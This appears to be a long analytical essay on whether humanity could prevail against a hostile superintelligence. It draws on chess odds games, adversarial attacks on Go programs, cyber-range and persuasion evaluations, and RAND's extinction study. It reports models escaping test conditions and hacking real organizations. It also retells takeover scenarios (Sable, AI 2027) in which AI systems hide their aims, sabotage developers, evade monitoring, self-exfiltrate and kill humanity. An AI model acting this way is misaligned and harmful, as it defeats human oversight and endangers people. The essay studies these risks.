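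Even with contempt, Leela played much worse with several pieces missing, especially bishops, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). It neglected the weaknesses that a missing bishop leaves among the pawns. The developers therefore trained networks for odds games. Members of the team describe the method in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* and the replies below it. They take an existing network and have it play 100,000 to 500,000 games, a piece or more down, against networks that imitate human players. The two sides never swap colors, so the new network learns to play one color from behind and to expect human moves from the other.

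*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the special network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had an extra knight and 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The best earlier result against grandmasters at that speed was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by another program, Komodo Dragon.

### Search-contempt

A further gain came from changing how the program looks ahead, because searching longer can make it worse at giving odds. Leela's search builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more visits on the promising ones. When it examines a trap, it at first mostly visits the natural reply, which falls into the trap. As it searches deeper, it finds the correct reply, shifts its visits there and abandons the trap, although a human might well have fallen for it.

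Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixes this by freezing the opponent's replies. After the search has visited an opponent's position N times, it stops updating and chooses among the replies in proportion to the visits so far:

P(reply a) = n(a) / N.

If N is 10, and the search has visited the natural but mistaken reply seven times and the correct one three times, it will continue to give the mistake a 70% probability, however bad that reply later turns out to be. Leela's own moves still get a full search. Joshi tested both methods by having Leela play without a queen against a fixed opponent.

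| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If we treat these percentages as expected scores, the gain at 800 positions is about 160 rating points. Joshi reports a similar gain of about 150 points for the Leela bots against humans online.

### What happened against strong players

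Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers and has published many of their results. His *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) cover the bots' matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) covers a slower match, and the same thread includes the result of Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world. The Leela Chess Zero project reported on a tournament in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* and on a prize challenge in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

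| Date | Human side | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Human wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 2, 5, 1 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0, 1, 8 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 1, 2, 13 |
| June 2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 2, 5, 7 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 5, 8, 18 |
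| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | Queen, with the human giving up a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20 points to 14 |

Nakamura's score at knight odds was very low, but much better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version and won none. Nakamura also drew a match of one-minute games in which Leela played without its queen.

In the March 2026 challenge, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters, who hold the two highest titles, then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, was the only one to come out ahead, though he lost more games than he won on his first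 day. Leela had no network trained for this handicap and used one made for rook odds. The next challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight, opened on March 21, 2026.

titotal's estimate of a safe handicap was therefore much too low, even though he had measured it honestly. By spring 2025, according to Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a player needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even in three-minute games with an extra queen. titotal's rating on that scale was 1200. The formula gives him about one chance in 8,000, although it is no more reliable here than it was for Stockfish, and he would do much better with more time.

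Leela did better than Stockfish without having to be a stronger chess program, because its developers trained it for these starting positions and for opponents who make human mistakes. Testing people against one capable opponent can therefore give them false confidence about facing another that is no more capable overall but is better at exploiting human weaknesses. People could make the same mistake if they judged their safety by the performance of today's AI systems, when nobody has trained those systems to defeat humans.

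His more general conclusion still holds, since Leela still loses at some handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate that a point of material is worth about 70 rating points, so giving up a queen instead of a knight lowers the program's effective rating by around 420 more points. But the more skilled side can keep finding ways to increase the advantage needed to beat it.

The rules of the prize challenge also suggest a defense, which is to get advice from another engine. Kaufman would not pay anyone he suspected of using a chess engine, because a player with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would win easily. Leela's tricks depend on the opponent missing the right reply. The weaker but controllable AI that titotal proposes would work very well as an adviser here, provided that it is honest.

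### More time to think

Benjamin beat Leela with an extra knight, while Caruana, a much stronger player, managed one draw in nine games in the same week. Benjamin had an hour for each game and Caruana had three minutes. Leela took only a second or two per move in both matches.

Extra time helps the weaker side more because that side already has a winning position and mainly needs to avoid mistakes. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a player with an extra queen at the time needed to be roughly as strong as Nakamura to break even with one minute for the whole game. The required rating fell to about 2550 with one extra second a move, and to about 2350 with five minutes.

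The Jerusalem tournament allows an estimate of how much the time was worth. Counting draws as half, Leela scored 22 points out of 31 against players with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula this is the performance of a player rated

2166 + 400 · log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 2321.

In three-minute games with the same handicap, Leela had scored 44.5 out of 59 against members of the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. That is a performance rating of about 2909. The Leela Chess Zero project concludes that the humans' extra time was worth about 600 points, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of 97%. The usual estimate for the difference between fast and slow chess is about 500 points.

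These were different groups of people, and many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who had probably improved faster than their ratings. If they were stronger than 2166, Leela performed above 2321 and the difference was less than 600. But the direction of the difference is consistent with everything else the team has seen. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a chess programmer objects that very fast games prove little because people make silly errors in them. Kaufman replies that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepts that the bot's rating would fall by several hundred points in slow games.

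Even with 90 minutes, the humans had to play extremely well to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with less than 97% accuracy, measured against Stockfish's moves, and some lost with 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until the human made one serious error, then usually won as the human made several smaller ones.

In a conflict with an AI, the attacker would partly set the pace. An attack that left governments a few minutes to respond would be like a one-minute game, while one that took years would give humans time to investigate, argue and correct their mistakes. But the human players gained so much from extra time because Leela couldn't use it to add pieces to the board. An AI that used a long conflict to acquire factories and computers might gain more from the delay than humans did.

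### Draws and survival

The humans in Jerusalem won 5 of their 31 games at rook odds (16%) and avoided defeat in 13 (42%). Nakamura won 2 of his 14 games and avoided defeat in 7. If the question is whether humanity would survive rather than win, the share of games won or drawn is the better comparison, and it is much higher than the share won.

Drawing is often easier than winning because a player can close the position instead of attacking. Below Kaufman's report on Nakamura, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three games in which he had an extra rook and drew against Leela. He locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares, in one game until move 125. Leela could not break through, so he did not have to outplay it to draw.

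Another example is the *fortress*, a position that the weaker side can hold forever with much less material. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes one in which White has extra rooks that can't reach the black king. A beginner can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to find that the game will be drawn under the rule limiting play to 50 moves without progress.

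However, Leela chose to allow some of the draws. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that the program assumes an opponent good enough to score 50%, so when it is still far behind, it will often allow a draw by repeating moves, because half a point is a good result from a losing position. Weaker players accept the draw. Similarly, an AI would accept a stand-off with humanity only if it expected fighting on to be worse, and it could reverse that decision later.

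The rules of chess also make a draw permanent. When the same position has occurred three times, either player can claim a draw, which ends the game. No such rule would end a stand-off between humans and an AI. A fortress in chess holds because no new pieces can arrive, but in a stand-off the side that was improving faster would have a reason to break the truce. Carlsmith's doubt that such a truce would be stable therefore applies here.

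### Go, and a weakness in superhuman programs

Go players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, lost to the program Fine Art despite a two-stone head start. That is a modest handicap, since among amateurs one stone offsets a difference of about one rank. But a few years later an amateur beat a superhuman Go program without a handicap.

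Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It practiced against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. But amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

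The attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a group of its opponent's stones. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although a competent human would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023, without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other leading programs.

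KataGo was much better than Pelrine at Go, but it was not efficient relative to him, because he could predict one kind of mistake it would make. This is good evidence against the idea that a superhuman system has no weaknesses that less capable opponents can exploit. Strong players had lost to such programs for years without noticing this weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three ways to remove the weakness. One gave KataGo extra training on positions that contained the trap, another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a different one. Some stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each improved program still won roughly 80% to 90% of their games. Most of these attackers used new forms of the ring trick.

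The case is encouraging for humans, but it depended on narrow conditions. The researchers could practice on a copy of KataGo as much as they wanted and had a machine to search for the flaw. Unlike KataGo, a superintelligence could presumably notice that it kept losing in the same way and look for the cause. According to the essay about Stockfish, a system can also have obvious blind spots and still win nearly always, because its opponents seldom manage to exploit them. Stockfish misjudges fortresses, yet its rating is more than 800 points above the human record.

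### What a board game leaves out

The rules of chess and Go are fixed, so no player can invent a weapon, turn an opponent's piece against them or move twice in a row. titotal thinks that new technology, betrayal and the far greater number of possible strategies would all favor the more intelligent party in a real conflict. That is probably right once a conflict has gone on for some time, but the lack of fixed rules favors humans if they act early. Caruana was not allowed to unplug Kaufman's computer, whereas titotal points out that people who caught a hostile AI early could fire a missile at its servers.

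In chess and Go, both players can also see the whole board, and both know that the game has started. A commenter under titotal's experiment objects to his picture of an AI that humans catch while it is weak, arguing that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. Of the things these games leave out, concealment most clearly favors the AI, because an AI could improve its position for years while its opponents thought they were at peace. Humans can hide things too. An AI might not know which of its computers had monitoring software, or whether an apparent chance to escape was a test, and it would have to be right about both before it acted.

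Chess and Go players can lose and try again. Xiong recovered from a bad first day, and titotal, playing with an extra rook, needed about 50 games to win one. Humanity could not learn from a total defeat. The AI would also lose some of its practice. The odds networks needed at least 100,000 games against imitation humans, and there are no records of wars between humans and machines from which to build a similar imitation of humanity. The AI could still practice smaller skills, such as persuasion or hacking, on individual people and companies.

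Before any conflict begins, developers can search an AI for flaws by running it through millions of invented situations, because they have a copy of it, as the researchers did with KataGo. The lack of a rematch favors humans here, but only if they search beforehand and the AI behaves in the tests as it would in a real conflict.

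## What present AI systems have been measured to do

Developers can also test what their systems can do. The argument that humans would lose depends on abilities such as hacking, persuading people and developing weapons, and researchers have measured several of these in present systems.

Most of the tests measure how often or how well a system completes a task when nobody is trying to stop it. They don't measure how much the system would control after people had noticed it, cut off its access and fought back. A low score is some reassurance, since a system that fails unopposed would probably fail against opponents too. But a high score doesn't show how much difference opponents would make, and the argument that humans would certainly lose depends on that.

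### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

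AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so these two results alone don't prove that the newer version was better. But it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

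Neither network had active defenders. The models also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger protection and no planted way in. It took five months to build, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it." The results, published on December 1, 2026, appear below with the earlier ones. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

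| Simulated network | Model | Complete successes | Who or what defended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 | Nobody |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 | Nobody |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated protection only |
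| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated protection only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection only |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models began without login details and had to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the research department, without being told how. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

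However, Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and had switched off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

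Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help.

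Simulations can leave out the oddities of real equipment. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models commercially, covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These results still measure skill, but they show that the improvement extended beyond AISI's simulated networks.

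### How much a security team could change

A simple calculation shows why the missing defenders matter. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of catching an intruder at each of 32 steps, independently of the other steps. The chance that the intruder gets through unnoticed is

0.95³² ≈ 19%.

An intruder that would complete 60% of its attacks with nobody watching now completes only about 12% undetected. It would complete 31% undetected if each step had a 2% chance of detection, and 2% if each step had a 10% chance. These detection rates are invented. A careful model might set off fewer alerts, and a fast one might finish before anyone read them. But an attacker with the same skill score can be a serious threat to one network and a minor one to another.

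A 12% chance of success is more useful to an attacker who can try again after failing. A criminal gang that attacks 20 companies with these odds has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. A hostile AI that needs its operators to trust it may not get a second try, because they could shut it down after the first failure. It could take more risks once it had copies running somewhere they couldn't reach.

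*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike. But defenders design the network, can watch what happens on it and can prepare to recover from an attack. Lohn found no single answer to whether AI will help one side more, because it will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes tests of frontier models in the defense of public-sector networks.

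Real attacks meet resistance, but The Straits Times reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It is hard to know how much of their success was due to the AI rather than the people using it.

### Persuading people

The best test of persuasion compared AI systems with people who had a record of success at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

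The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the unrelated chat, and how many points further the AI systems moved them.

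| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

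In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would barely outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to charity is a very mild case of that, so these results don't refute the exact prediction. But the broader idea that there is little room to improve on human persuasion now looks wrong, at least in text conversations.

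But the reason for the AI's lead partly supports them. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was. At similar length and speed, the AI may have been no better than a very good debater. However, an AI trying to persuade people would have no reason to slow down, so its speed would still be an advantage in practice.

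Persuasion seems to have depended more on the number of claims than on their accuracy. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

These results don't measure how well an AI can persuade someone who is resisting, such as a bank manager whose colleagues are telling her to hang up. The AI and the debaters talked to different people, so neither had to answer the other's arguments. Participants had agreed to take part and were being paid, and nobody had warned them that the other party might be hostile.

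The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Donations to charity no longer differed detectably. An AI that needed lasting supporters would have to keep talking to them. Fading would protect people much less against an AI that needed someone to act only once, such as by opening a door or approving a payment.

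### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. In spring 2025 the professionals were still clearly ahead. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but it is weak evidence about current AI systems because the ones tested are now well over a year old.

Even a tie with the best humans would not show that forecasting has little headroom. Suppose the best human forecasters give a 70% chance to each of a large set of events, and 70% of them happen. Under the same logarithmic score as in the earlier rain example, their average is

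0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61,

where 0 would be perfect. Somebody who says 60% every time scores −0.63, hardly worse. If the remaining uncertainty is pure chance, nobody can beat −0.61, and forecasters of very different ability will look almost equal.

But the events might differ in ways the humans have missed. Suppose two-thirds of them really have a 95% chance of happening and the other third only 20%, which still averages 70%. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart scores about −0.30, halving the loss. We can't tell from human results alone which situation we are in, because the humans score −0.61 in both. We would find out only if some forecaster, human or machine, did much better.

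The outcomes predicted in forecasting tournaments, such as election results, also don't change in response to an AI's predictions. But an army that learns its enemy has predicted its plan can choose another. Tournament scores therefore measure forecasting skill, but they are weak evidence of how well an AI would predict opponents who were trying to surprise it.

### Laboratory biology

To make a biological weapon, an AI would need a way to do laboratory work as well as the necessary knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI advice could help people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the models' usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, they attempted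 tasks modeled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group tended to get further in every task. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

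The models had done very well on written biology tests, so the gap between their written knowledge and the practical results was large. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not always recognize the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that are hard to put in writing.

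This trial measured how much skill AI could pass on to beginners. The organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and nobody tried to stop the participants, so the trial did not test whether they could have obtained materials or avoided attention. The result supports the view that physical work slows an AI down, but mainly when it relies on untrained helpers. An AI that recruited experienced biologists or controlled good laboratory robots would avoid much of the difficulty. Later models may also give better advice.

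### Agents acting together

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents under test had taken part in an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is evidence of power gained as well as skill, because the target was a real company. It is also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of an AI would work together, although these agents were in the same test and did not belong to rival companies or governments.

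The attack was one of several. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) describes incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test conditions, reached the internet and hacked organizations. Human resistance sometimes worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one developer refused malicious code offered by an agent. Holding computers against governments determined to take them back would still be much harder than breaking into some of them for a while.

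### From better than experts to far better than all of them

A test can show that a system is better than experts without showing by how much. AISI also measures a *time horizon*, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which means growth of

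2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year.

Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what AISI's longest tasks can measure. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under AISI's limit on how much text a model can process, so a more capable system could not have scored higher on them. AISI could add longer tasks, but human hours can't measure a task that no human can do. A superintelligence could presumably do many such tasks, and Yudkowsky's premise about options we don't know exist refers to them.

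Zero Energy had the same limitation. Both Astra models solved it every time, so they differed visibly only in time and cost. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for the older model, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer one. Similarly, no one could have predicted from a chess program's narrow win over a world champion how well Leela would later play without a queen.

The failures of present systems are also a poor guide to the limits of a superintelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, and the next models tested solved it in every completed run. The same model can also do better with more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over 18 months on AISI's two earlier ranges. Each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same number of completed steps, with no sign of a limit.

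Progress this fast may not carry over to other fields. Lohn points out that cyber is unusually well suited to AI because it is entirely digital, so a model can practice and see the results quickly. Laboratory work and war offer far fewer chances for this kind of practice.

A system far better at nearly all mental work could do anything a present model can, given the same access. A superintelligence could therefore break into networks like Zero Energy and persuade strangers by text better than debate champions can. But by the time one existed, humans would probably have AI systems at least as good as today's, so some of the weaknesses that present models exploit might be gone.

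## Studies of how humanity could be wiped out or lose power

An AI would have to do much more than break into a company's network to kill eight billion people. Some researchers have tried to work out the further steps by asking whether an AI could use known dangers, such as nuclear war, to kill everyone. Others have written stories that start in a world much like today's and end with humans dead or powerless.

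### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted nothing short of complete extinction.

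The table combines Vermeer's account with the passages of the report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Even the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
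| Deliberate climate change | Yes, in principle | The work would be industrial in scale and would have to stay hidden |

Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard, but the study did not confirm its starting hypothesis. The team called the climate route a potential falsification of that hypothesis, but said AI's part in such a plan was unclear. Vermeer's article is more alarming about disease than the report is. He writes that the team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, while the report says only that the team could not determine whether pandemics were likely to cause extinction.

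Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone, as Vermeer's figures show. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99995% of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 4,000. However, the 800,000 survivors would be scattered around the world rather than living in one community. The report also warns that survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that a capable adversary might use several methods together. Assessing each route to extinction separately therefore makes survival look somewhat more likely than it is.

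According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, though he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps by accident. Today's systems fall well short of that. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they could not make humanity lose control.

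The list is less reassuring about a conflict with a superintelligence. Such a system would by definition be better than any human at persuasion and deception, and a conflict could give it a reason to wipe out humans. It would still need control of physical systems and the ability to operate without human workers, which intelligence alone does not provide.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about dangers to humanity, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that human analysts had thought of. The group also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that had won control in this way could then take as long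 as it needed to cause extinction.

The second objection is stronger because it shows that the team studied only the fastest way to die out. But the Rotterdam figure understates what the surrender required. Germany had invaded with a large army, which then occupied the country for five years, and an AI would also need some means of occupation. The Dutch also got their country back because other countries were still fighting, whereas no country would be left to liberate the others after a worldwide surrender to an AI.

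### Two stories of defeat

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company named Galvanic. Sable hides its aims from the company, copies itself to the outside, and gathers money, hardware and human helpers while nobody knows it has escaped. Later it starts a pandemic that people do not trace to it. Sable still needs people to run the factories and power stations, so it does not try to kill everyone at once. The disease makes humanity depend more on AI, both for medicine and to replace lost workers. The last humans die only after Sable has robots and much better technology of its own.

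Sable steals its first access and gains more because people need its help. The story assumes that Sable can act in almost complete secrecy and has time to build an economy that can run without humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one illustration of how humans could lose rather than as a forecast. MIRI, the research institute where both work, expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods, and that claim does not depend on the details of Sable's plan.

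AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which humans instead give the AI its access. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without trying to reach a particular ending. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a system that secretly works against the company. Researchers find signs of sabotage in September 2027, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests.

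In this scenario, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress and military leaders by December 2027. It could perhaps stage a coup, but humans might still manage to switch it off, so it waits and mostly follows the rules. In 2028 it directs the building of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The Chinese AI works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a secret deal with it against both the United States and China. In 2029 a joint successor replaces the two systems under a treaty that people believe protects them. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

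In the AI 2027 scenario, humans probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. They lose control during a period of prosperity, about two and a half years before the attack. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say the story would still work if the AI, Agent-5, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it asks for things that officials already want to give it.

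Secrecy partly fails in this story, but humans still lose because they do not act on what they find. The committee vote would have been tied if one member had changed sides. In an alternative ending, the company goes back to a system whose reasoning people can monitor, and a small group of humans ends up in control. Both endings start from the same technology and the same misaligned AI, so whether humans survive depends on a decision made before any open conflict.

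*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario's takeover ending gives only one side the benefits of superhuman AI. It argues that if defenders had them too, an attack with engineered disease would be far from certain to kill everyone. This is a fair criticism of the final attack taken alone, but in the scenario the defenders' best AI is the attacker, and it controls the industry that would produce their defenses. The objection therefore works only if humans still have capable AI systems they can trust in 2030, and the scenario assumes they do not.

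### Why an AI might need people alive

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because it would run on chips that need electricity, and people operate the power stations, repair the grid and make the spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, which depends on a few specialized companies in different parts of the world, and much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it from other engineers.

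Electricity would be a more urgent problem for the AI than making chips, because without power it would stop almost immediately. If chips last six years on average and fail at random, the fraction still working after t years is e^(−t/6), so half would still work after 6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.2 years and a tenth after about 14. An AI that could keep the power on would therefore have several years to learn how to make chips.

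*Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes a stronger skeptical argument to one speaker, who reasons that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself, so an AI that destroyed civilization would die out while some humans survived. This could happen if the AI attacked by mistake or didn't care about surviving. AI Impacts accepts that a system without long-term goals might do this, but such a system would also have less reason to seek power. A system that plans well would foresee the problem and look for a way around it.

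One way an AI could stop depending on humans is to wait until robots can do their work. AI Impacts argues that capable mechanical hands would not be enough, since most people have capable hands and still can't make a computer chip. The AI would have to practice the whole process before relying on it, and humans would notice it running its own chip factories and power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims.

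In *AI 2027*, people notice the robot factories and welcome them because they make investors rich and supply two armies. The AI's preparation therefore takes place in public, with government support. Another RAND publication warns that a software update might one day give a hostile AI control of millions of robots already in use. Being able to see such preparation protects people only if they recognize it as preparation and are willing to stop something profitable.

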